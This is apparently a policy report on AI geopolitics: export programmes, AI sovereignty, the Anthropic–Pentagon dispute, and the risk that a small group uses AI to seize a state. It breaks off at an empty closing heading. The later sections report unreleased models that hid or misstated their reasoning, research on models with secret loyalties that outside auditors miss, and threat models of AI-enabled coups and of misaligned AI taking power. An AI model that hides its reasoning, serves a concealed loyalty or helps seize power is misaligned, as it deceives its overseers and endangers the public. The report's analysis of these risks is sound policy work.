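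In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead them (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026). American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a complete system.

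The 78 applications came from sellers, so they are not evidence of foreign demand. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, a business software company that leads one of the 33 groups, already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Washington gains little influence by helping Salesforce sell to the same customers, and would gain more from a sale that would otherwise have gone to Huawei.

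Buyers also have to believe that the service will continue. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said after the June withdrawal that such sudden, arbitrary bans showed that officials no longer valued the strategy behind the programme. An unnamed industry figure said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off at any time. Both comments appear in 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios report.

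Qatar has nevertheless chosen to rely on the United States. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the chips in the deal at "tens of billions of dollars". At an assumed $40,000 a chip, $20 billion would buy 500,000, enough to train frontier models. But as Tugendhat and Ahlberg observe in *The Two Empires of AI*, Gulf states have money and energy but not enough elite researchers. Qatar will probably run other people's models on chips that it must replace within a few years, and it will need Washington's permission each time it replaces them.

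The dependence is partly mutual. If American companies come to rely on data centres in the Gulf, the host governments will gain some leverage over them, and Washington will have more to defend. Clancy and Naugle (2026) note in *AI Sovereignty* that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

### Downloading Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models, which users can run on their own machines, offer a cheaper way to avoid American control. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen that researchers at McGill University in Montreal trained on 20 African languages. Its 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one good chip. But the best free models are still expensive to run. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs at least 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

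Rohozinski calls China's strategy of offering downloadable models "soft power as a download", and thinks each American restriction strengthens the case for using them. But a downloaded model gives Beijing much less power than a cloud service gives Washington. Beijing cannot switch off a copy running on somebody else's computers or learn anything from it. Beijing's influence comes from the political slant of the model's answers, which users can partly remove by retraining, and from users' desire for the next version.

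American companies dominate chatbot use, while Chinese companies are strongest among developers who want to modify a model. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of open-model downloads over the previous year and Americans for 15.8 per cent. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 per cent of traffic on average in the year to November 2025, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. These two figures are not shares of the world market, because OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models and its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run their own copies.

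DeepSeek's market share also varies by country. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that it was 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia, but only 18 per cent in Ethiopia and 17 per cent in Zimbabwe. It was highest where American services were blocked or restricted. These numbers are about a year old, and Chinese models have probably gained market share since, because they have improved and remain cheaper.

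Malaysia shows how far a developing country can go in using both American and Chinese suppliers. It has attracted American data centres, with Microsoft and Google each investing about $2 billion. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would also run DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, with 3,000 in place by 2026. Washington had just warned that using those chips anywhere might break American export rules, and the minister's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei within a day. Malaysians can still download DeepSeek's models, so the country has more freedom to choose its models than its chips.

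On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or give a foreigner control of the company that owns it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese companies can still serve foreigners through apps, websites and programming interfaces. But they would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad.

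The Chinese journalist 荣 (2026) gives the thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. The restricted list would include any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the ten best in the world. Kimi K3 is large enough to qualify, but the draft exempts technology that is already public. The exemption does not cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is also large enough but which Baidu has kept closed. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Beijing forbade the sale in April 2026.

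The draft seems to aim more at sales of companies and secrets than at free downloads, but publishing a restricted model would also count as an export. The Commerce Ministry promises to license such releases automatically, almost as soon as a company applies (新华网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). It also offers easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Beijing could later block a release by refusing a licence, and countries that had built on Chinese models would be stuck with the old versions. Reuters reported in July that officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

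### Building, pooling and specialising

A country that trusts neither supplier can seek AI sovereignty, the ability to build, run or at least keep using advanced AI without permission from another state or a company. Tugendhat and Ahlberg's stricter definition requires a state to design, train and operate its own foundational systems. They think only the United States and China come close, and that Britain does not qualify despite having Google DeepMind, because an American company owns the lab. By the strictest standard, the United States would not qualify either, since it needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines.

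Clancy and Naugle treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. They propose measuring the shares of a country's compute and available frontier models that come from domestic sources. A country that gets 60 of its 100 units of compute from its own data centres but has access only to foreign frontier models would score 0.6 for compute and zero for models. The compute score would overstate the country's sovereignty if all the chips were American.

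France is the main European country trying to build its own models. At a summit in Paris in February 2025 it announced €109 billion of AI investment, and its leading AI company, Mistral, makes models for customers who want a European supplier. But much of that money was to come from abroad, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral trains on Nvidia's chips. Winter-Levy and Leicht see no sign that Mistral is closing the gap with the most advanced models. They warn that an underfunded attempt could leave a country in an unprofitable second tier.

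A country can build a useful model for much less. In September 2025 Switzerland released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that Swiss researchers trained on a national supercomputer using text in more than 1,000 languages. Apertus does not compete with the best American models, but nobody can take it away from the Swiss, and it works as a fallback for jobs that do not need one of those models.

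Pooling resources would let countries afford larger projects. In 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Five of them would have about as many chips as Qatar could buy for $20 billion in the example above, but the EU's economy is many times larger. EU members would also have to agree on where to build the gigafactories and who gets to use them, and most of the chips would still be American.

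Specialising gives a country something to bargain with, as the Netherlands has with ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Winter-Levy and Leicht suggest that Japan and South Korea could gain similar leverage in robotics, where American capacity is limited. Leverage is strongest when buyers keep needing what a country supplies. Chip factories always need ASML's parts and engineers, whereas India could sell its store of professional data once and then have nothing left to offer. Still, the Dutch government cannot use its leverage entirely as it likes, because ASML uses American components and Washington has been able to limit the company's sales to China since 2019.

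### What governments say and what they buy

European governments talk as if they are moving away from Washington. In November 2025 the leaders of France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty. In a March 2026 poll cited by Chatham House, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington could suddenly restrict their access to important technology. They had some reason to think so, because in early 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, during talks about minerals.

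Their purchases have changed much less. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud storage market. The Austrian army has moved its IT systems from an American provider to a European one, the Dutch defence ministry plans its own cloud, and ASML has invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. These moves are small beside what the largest American companies spend on AI. Moving a large organisation's data takes years, so market shares lag behind decisions, and new contracts would be a better measure. Chatham House expects Europe to need more than a decade to replace some of its military dependencies.

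The United States is also pressing its allies to keep buying from American companies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that Washington would take a negative view of any European tender that excluded them. Washington also offers rewards. In August 2026 the State Department began a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

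On this evidence, most countries are aligning with the United States on chips and cloud services but hedging on models, where a Chinese alternative costs little to try. Qatar and Britain have moved closer to the United States, Malaysia deals with both powers, and France is securing alternatives while keeping its American suppliers. None has abandoned American suppliers. But many stay because they have no good substitute, which is a weaker basis for leadership than consent. AI has so far increased American power over allies while making them less comfortable with that power. If European or Chinese products become good enough for most work, the United States could lose customers much faster than today's market shares suggest.

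## Do governments or companies hold the power over advanced AI?

In the United States, companies decide which AI systems to build and know the most about what those systems can do. The government can stop a company from selling a system, but has found it much harder to make a company supply one on terms the company rejects. The government also depends on companies to report what they have discovered.

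### Do AI companies rival states?

The political analyst Ian Bremmer wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, which he thinks regulators cannot reach. Segal agrees that the companies' power is becoming comparable to that of countries in some respects. The claim covers four kinds of power: money, knowledge, control of infrastructure and the ability to set rules.

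Companies are spending on the scale of a state. The four largest American spenders announced $650 billion for 2026, about three-quarters of what the federal government spent on defence in 2024. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. But companies have to persuade customers, investors and lenders to give them money, while a government can tax.

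The case that companies hold the power is strongest for knowledge. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and paid for the early internet, so their own experts understood both. Segal warns that regulators now understand frontier AI less well than its developers do, and could be unprepared for a breakthrough.

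Control of infrastructure gives companies power mainly over weak states. Segal thinks they could cut such a state off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content. Elon Musk set a precedent with satellite internet in September 2022, when he refused Ukraine's request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. AI companies could not easily cut off Washington, because their largest data centres are on American soil and need American permits and electricity. Someone could copy a model abroad in hours, but running it for millions of customers takes many chips, and Washington licenses their export.

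The safety tests that companies adopt often become the standard before any parliament has voted. Companies also try to influence who makes the laws. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. The companies would have more influence over Congress if they agreed with one another.

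Only states can lawfully use force, imprison people and decide what happens on their territory. *Silicon Sovereigns* compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which had its own army and, according to the paper, controlled half of world trade in the early nineteenth century. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773 and took over its rule of India in 1858, so the British state took 85 years to subdue it. AI companies have no armies, so they should be easier to subdue, but AI is moving fast, and a government might not have that long.

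### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began to use Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. The terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's decision. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

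That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

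Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The order to contractors was potentially the most damaging measure. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 because many of its customers also worked for the government. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

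Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. She also noted that the Pentagon's negotiator had emailed Amodei about a possible contract on 4 March, a day after the designation, saying "we are very close here".

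On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing military work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also worried that an overly restricted model could shut down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

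The judges disagreed partly about how far to trust a supplier. Nobody can yet inspect a model and be certain how it will behave, so Katsas's fear has some basis. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. The Pentagon saw Anthropic as different because the company had openly refused its terms.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the government, arguing that armed forces cannot plan properly if a company they depend on keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian work.

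Neither side has given way on the two forbidden uses. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

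A company's bargaining power depends less on its size than on how far ahead of its competitors it is. The Pentagon could risk a quarrel with Anthropic because it had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. But officials returned to Anthropic when it had something they wanted. On 7 April the company announced that it would offer its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, began to use the model around that time.

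### The order of June 2026

The government got its way much more quickly in June. On the 12th the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July.

A government can more easily stop a company from doing something than make it do something well. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's engineers to supply a product and keep improving it, and unwilling engineers can do that badly or resign. The Commerce Department only needed Anthropic to take two models off the market. It could easily check whether Anthropic had obeyed, and breaking export law can be a crime.

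Customers abroad had to go back to weaker models or use a competitor's. If a new model stays at the frontier for about six months, they lost access for a tenth of that time. They also had less recourse than Anthropic, which could lobby officials in Washington or go to an American court.

An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework in which the government would see the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not licensing. But OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. A normal licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about this one, according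 to The Information. Secrecy gives officials more power over companies, because a company that does not know the criteria has to keep officials happy.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

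The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

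The companies accepted outside scrutiny, and the government settled for promises it cannot enforce. The companies probably got the better deal, because each can choose and pay its own auditor. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits, and Congress created a board to inspect the auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, which gives the companies a reason to keep their promises even without penalties.

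### The weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government before the public. On 2 December the NSA called for a faster move to newer encryption standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies supported the call, while American officials said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

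Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December to calm these fears. The two companies had consulted the government closely about "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore cannot check their claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

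The government and the companies wanted the same thing in this case, so neither had to give way. But the government had depended on the companies to disclose the weaknesses. For decades, intelligence agencies were the most likely to find such weaknesses and could keep them secret for spying. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which learned of the weaknesses from Washington, confirmed that the discovery was new, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The NSA might have already known of them and said nothing, but its sudden call for a faster change suggests that it hadn't known.

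The episode also strengthened the American government's position abroad, because the companies reported to Washington first and it could decide which allies to brief. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, said the companies had promised in the accord to act responsibly. Nine months earlier, the same administration had called one of them a risk to national security.

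### Models that companies do not release

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her Axios article relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

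OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. In Mills's account, neither company denied that the stronger models exist, and there is public evidence that they do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

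Unreleased models make the companies more powerful, partly because a company can use its best model for its own research while everyone else works with a weaker one. Suppose, for illustration, that the internal model is six months ahead of the public one and doubles the company's rate of progress. In the next six months, the company would make a year's worth of progress at the public pace. If competitors kept to that pace, its lead would grow from six months to a year. A company could get further ahead of its customers as well as its competitors this way.

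Rules that depend on a model's release do not apply to models that companies keep for internal use. For example, a right to examine models for 30 days before release would not let the government see a model that is never released. The Commerce Department could still forbid the model's export, but that would change little if the company had never meant to sell it.

Mills also describes an arrangement in which the companies would keep the strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them, in fields such as science and mathematics. Customers would get a drug design or a mathematical proof without using the model that produced it. Other countries would depend on American companies even more than they do now, because they could not test the model or choose what to ask it.

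Two things limit this power. Frontier AI is very expensive, so a company that holds back its best work may lose customers to one that doesn't. Owning a model also does not guarantee control over it. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it. If developers cannot tell what a model is doing, neither they nor the government fully control it.

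### Outside evaluators in the laboratories

Some companies now give outsiders internal access to examine their models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners American regulators station in large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

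OpenAI followed in mid-November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Putting evaluators inside the company is the most promising answer to the problem of unreleased models, because they do not have to wait for a release. But METR's staff have less power than bank examiners, who work for the state, have a legal right to see a bank's records, and report to an agency that can order the bank to change. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and they can only publish what they find. A bad report might still do a lot of damage to a company that needs the trust of investors and regulators. Six people also cannot watch everything,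 particularly if AI systems do much of a company's research.

### Four possible settlements

The proposals for a more lasting balance between governments and companies differ mainly in who owns the models and who can stop them.

| Settlement | Who owns the models | How the government can stop one | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Companies | By persuasion, or with laws meant for other purposes | Only if the companies agree |
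| Licensing | Companies | By refusing or withdrawing a licence | Only if training or internal use needs a licence |
| Partnership | Companies, sometimes with the state as part-owner | Through contracts or shares | If the contract says so |
| Nationalisation | The state | By giving an order | Yes |

Voluntary commitments suit a technology that changes faster than laws can. They work as long as every company thinks it is better off keeping them than breaking them. A company that is losing the AI race, or close to winning it, has the most reason to break them.

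Licensing would make the duties binding and could allow companies to appeal against decisions. Its main weakness is that it needs officials who understand the models, and the best experts work for the companies. Officials could also misuse it. If the Pentagon could punish Anthropic under a law about sabotage, a hostile administration could do more harm by refusing it a licence to train models. A court could overturn the refusal, but Anthropic waited 17 days after suing for Lin to suspend the measures, and more than five months for her ruling. When progress is very fast, a company could lose its lead in that time.

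Segal favours a partnership with a "productive and predictable" balance between companies and the state, and warns that politicising the relationship would make foreign customers distrust American technology. The government could offer electricity, protection from spies and secure contracts in return for access to the strongest models. In August 2025, it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel. But a government that owns shares in an AI company profits from its growth, and may be slower to restrain it.

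Nationalisation would give the government the most control over advanced AI. Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could be trusted to guard or command such a system. Nuclear technology is a precedent. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency, owned the country's plants for making bomb material, and Congress did not allow private companies to own reactors until 1954.

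The government had paid for the nuclear plants, whereas private investors own the AI companies. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic alone was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, which is twice the 2024 defence budget.

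The government would also need the staff to stay. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in its case against the Pentagon, which suggests that many researchers might refuse to work under military direction. Forethought's *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising development in a single project would be a mistake because it would concentrate power. Whoever ran the project would face no domestic competitor, so a small group could seize power more easily.

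The government could gain much of the control without buying anything. The Defense Production Act might let it direct a company's compute or demand first use of a model, though it is uncertain whether the act would let officials dictate how a company trains one. In an emergency, such as a war or the theft of a model, the government would probably take measures like these before nationalising a company outright, because a president could order them at once.

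### How China controls its companies

In China, the Communist Party clearly has authority over companies. Segal writes that the interests of the state and the companies do not always coincide, but that the party sets long-term strategy and directs private effort towards it. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to bring technologies such as AI quickly into the armed forces. He considers the stable relationship between the party and companies an advantage over the United States.

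The Chinese Communist Party can control companies in several ways. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. State bodies hold small "golden shares" in some technology companies, which can include a board seat. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them in a speech. Ma largely disappeared from public life, and nobody expected him to sue. The American company Anthropic also criticised its government, but it sued and won one of its two cases.

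The party can command its companies, but it also needs them to invent things, which it cannot bring about by decree. The wider campaign against technology companies that followed the Ant decision wiped out more than $1 trillion of their market value and discouraged private investment. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other business leaders, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, to a meeting where he encouraged private companies to grow.

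The American and Chinese systems differ less in an emergency than in ordinary times. The US government took two frontier models off the market in June without passing a new law, and the Chinese government could do the same. They differ more in whether a company can refuse to help its government. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A Chinese company that tried this would have little chance of success, so the Chinese government can probably put its companies' AI to military use with less delay. But this government can also make mistakes more easily, because an engineer who thinks a system is too unreliable for a weapon has fewer ways to say so.

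## Could a small group use AI to take over the leading state?

A small group could use AI to take over the leading state only if AI did most of the work that now requires officials, soldiers and analysts. AI has not replaced those people in any country, so the danger is mainly in the future. But that danger could grow quickly, and most proposed safeguards are voluntary or do not exist yet.

### Why rulers have needed so many people

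Nobody can run a country alone. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to issue the orders, police to arrest opponents and soldiers to stop anyone who interferes. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn the public. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it.

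In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which would be unnecessary with AI systems built to obey one person.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check even in an established democracy. They describe three risk factors: AI loyal to particular leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful systems.

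Human officials are loyal to the law, their colleagues and their own consciences as well as to their superiors, but an organisation could build AI that obeys only the person at the top. If a president replaced enough staff and soldiers with such systems, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Making AI follow the chain of command looks like ordinary good management, so this could begin without a plot.

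A concealed loyalty is harder to notice. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) defines it as a model's orientation towards one actor's interests, created deliberately and not disclosed to the people who use or inspect the model. That actor could be a company executive or a foreign government. Davidson and his co-authors fear that once AI does most of the work of building its successors, a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later ones. Armed forces might then adopt those systems without knowing whose interests they serve.

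Researchers have already created AI models with simple secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that open-weight models can acquire narrow loyalties that auditors miss when they can only question the model from outside. Nobody has shown that a model can secretly pursue someone's interests across many situations. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended. Users caught it easily because they could see the searches, but a deliberate loyalty would be better hidden.

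Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else, for instance to plan strategy, persuade the public or break into computer systems. Unreleased models already give some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI this advantage. An intelligence explosion could greatly increase it, and a company whose AI did its research could limit access to very few people.

A head of state has legal authority and commands the armed forces, while the head of an AI company has the technology and employs the people who understand it. Each lacks much of what the other has, so they would be more dangerous together than alone.

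### Could rivals, soldiers or judges stop it?

The United States has several frontier AI companies only months apart in capability. If one helped plot a coup, the others could use their own AI to expose or resist it. Davidson and his co-authors reply that one project might pull far ahead in an intelligence explosion, and that a government could merge the projects into one. They want any such merger to include strong protections against a coup.

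Software also cannot occupy a capital, and the United States has very few robots that could replace its roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops. Davidson and his co-authors answer that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. But those coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene, and a group with a few robot battalions could not count on that if most American soldiers were still human. The objection weakens as armed forces automate, or if the takeover needs little violence, as when an elected president ignores the courts and postpones an election.

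Courts and Congress can declare an order illegal, but they rely on other people to act on their decisions. Legal checks are strong for now because those people can refuse to carry out illegal orders. Soldiers have a reason to refuse a plainly illegal order because they can go to prison for obeying it, but an AI system does not face that threat. Davidson and his co-authors conclude that lawmakers should decide how government AI must treat illegal orders before AI replaces many of the people in government.

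A plot is also hard to keep secret, but AI would make secrecy easier by reducing the number of people who know. Suppose that each participant has a 1 per cent chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others. With 500 participants, the chance that nobody gives it away is less than 1 per cent. With ten, it is about 90 per cent. AI systems could also report the plot, but copies of one model would probably all report it or all stay silent, so a thousand copies would be little more likely to expose it than one.

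One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter would have to trust AI to seize power and would have few people to help control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. That risk should deter a careful plotter, particularly while developers find their own best models hard to control. It would not deter an overconfident or desperate one, whose attempt would endanger everyone else too.

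### The intelligence curse

Citizens could also lose their influence without a coup. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares advanced AI to oil as a source of government revenue. Most governments depend on taxes on people's work, so they benefit from schools, roads, reliable courts and open debate, which make people more productive. People can also bargain for more because the state needs their work. If AI did the work, governments could get their revenue from AI companies instead. Spending on citizens would then bring in little money, and citizens could no longer bargain by going on strike.

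The United States is a long way from this. In the 2024 fiscal year, taxes on personal income and payrolls supplied about 84 per cent of federal revenue, and the tax on corporate profits about 11 per cent. Those shares would shift as AI replaced workers, so tracking them would give early warning.

The comparison depends on the "resource curse", the finding that countries rich in oil or minerals often have worse governments and slower growth. Researchers disagree about how far resources cause this. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did help dictators survive after the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and began to collect most of the profit.

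If Andersen and Ross are right, who owns the resource matters a great deal. American AI profits go mainly to private shareholders, so Washington still has to tax them, and nationalising the companies would make the United States more like an oil state. Private ownership is also dangerous, because a few very rich companies could gain great influence over a government that relied on them for revenue.

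Some rulers with oil money still provide for their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned just over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to only 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that fear.

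Norway found oil when it was already a stable democracy, and its people benefited greatly. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts it with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but one reader objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to prove anything about institutions. Studies of many countries provide better evidence. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Princeton University also describes a theoretical model in which regions have an advantage if their people are educated and have strong social ties before extraction begins. In that model, though, a shock can make even a diversified region dependent on its resource, and escape is difficult.

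This research is mildly reassuring about the United States, which already has elections, courts and an educated population. But oil states still need people to fight, police and administer. If AI did those jobs too, citizens would lose more influence than they have lost in any oil state. The argument also assumes that AI can do almost every job and stay under its owners' control, which the same reader found implausible.

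### Do AI models refuse to help?

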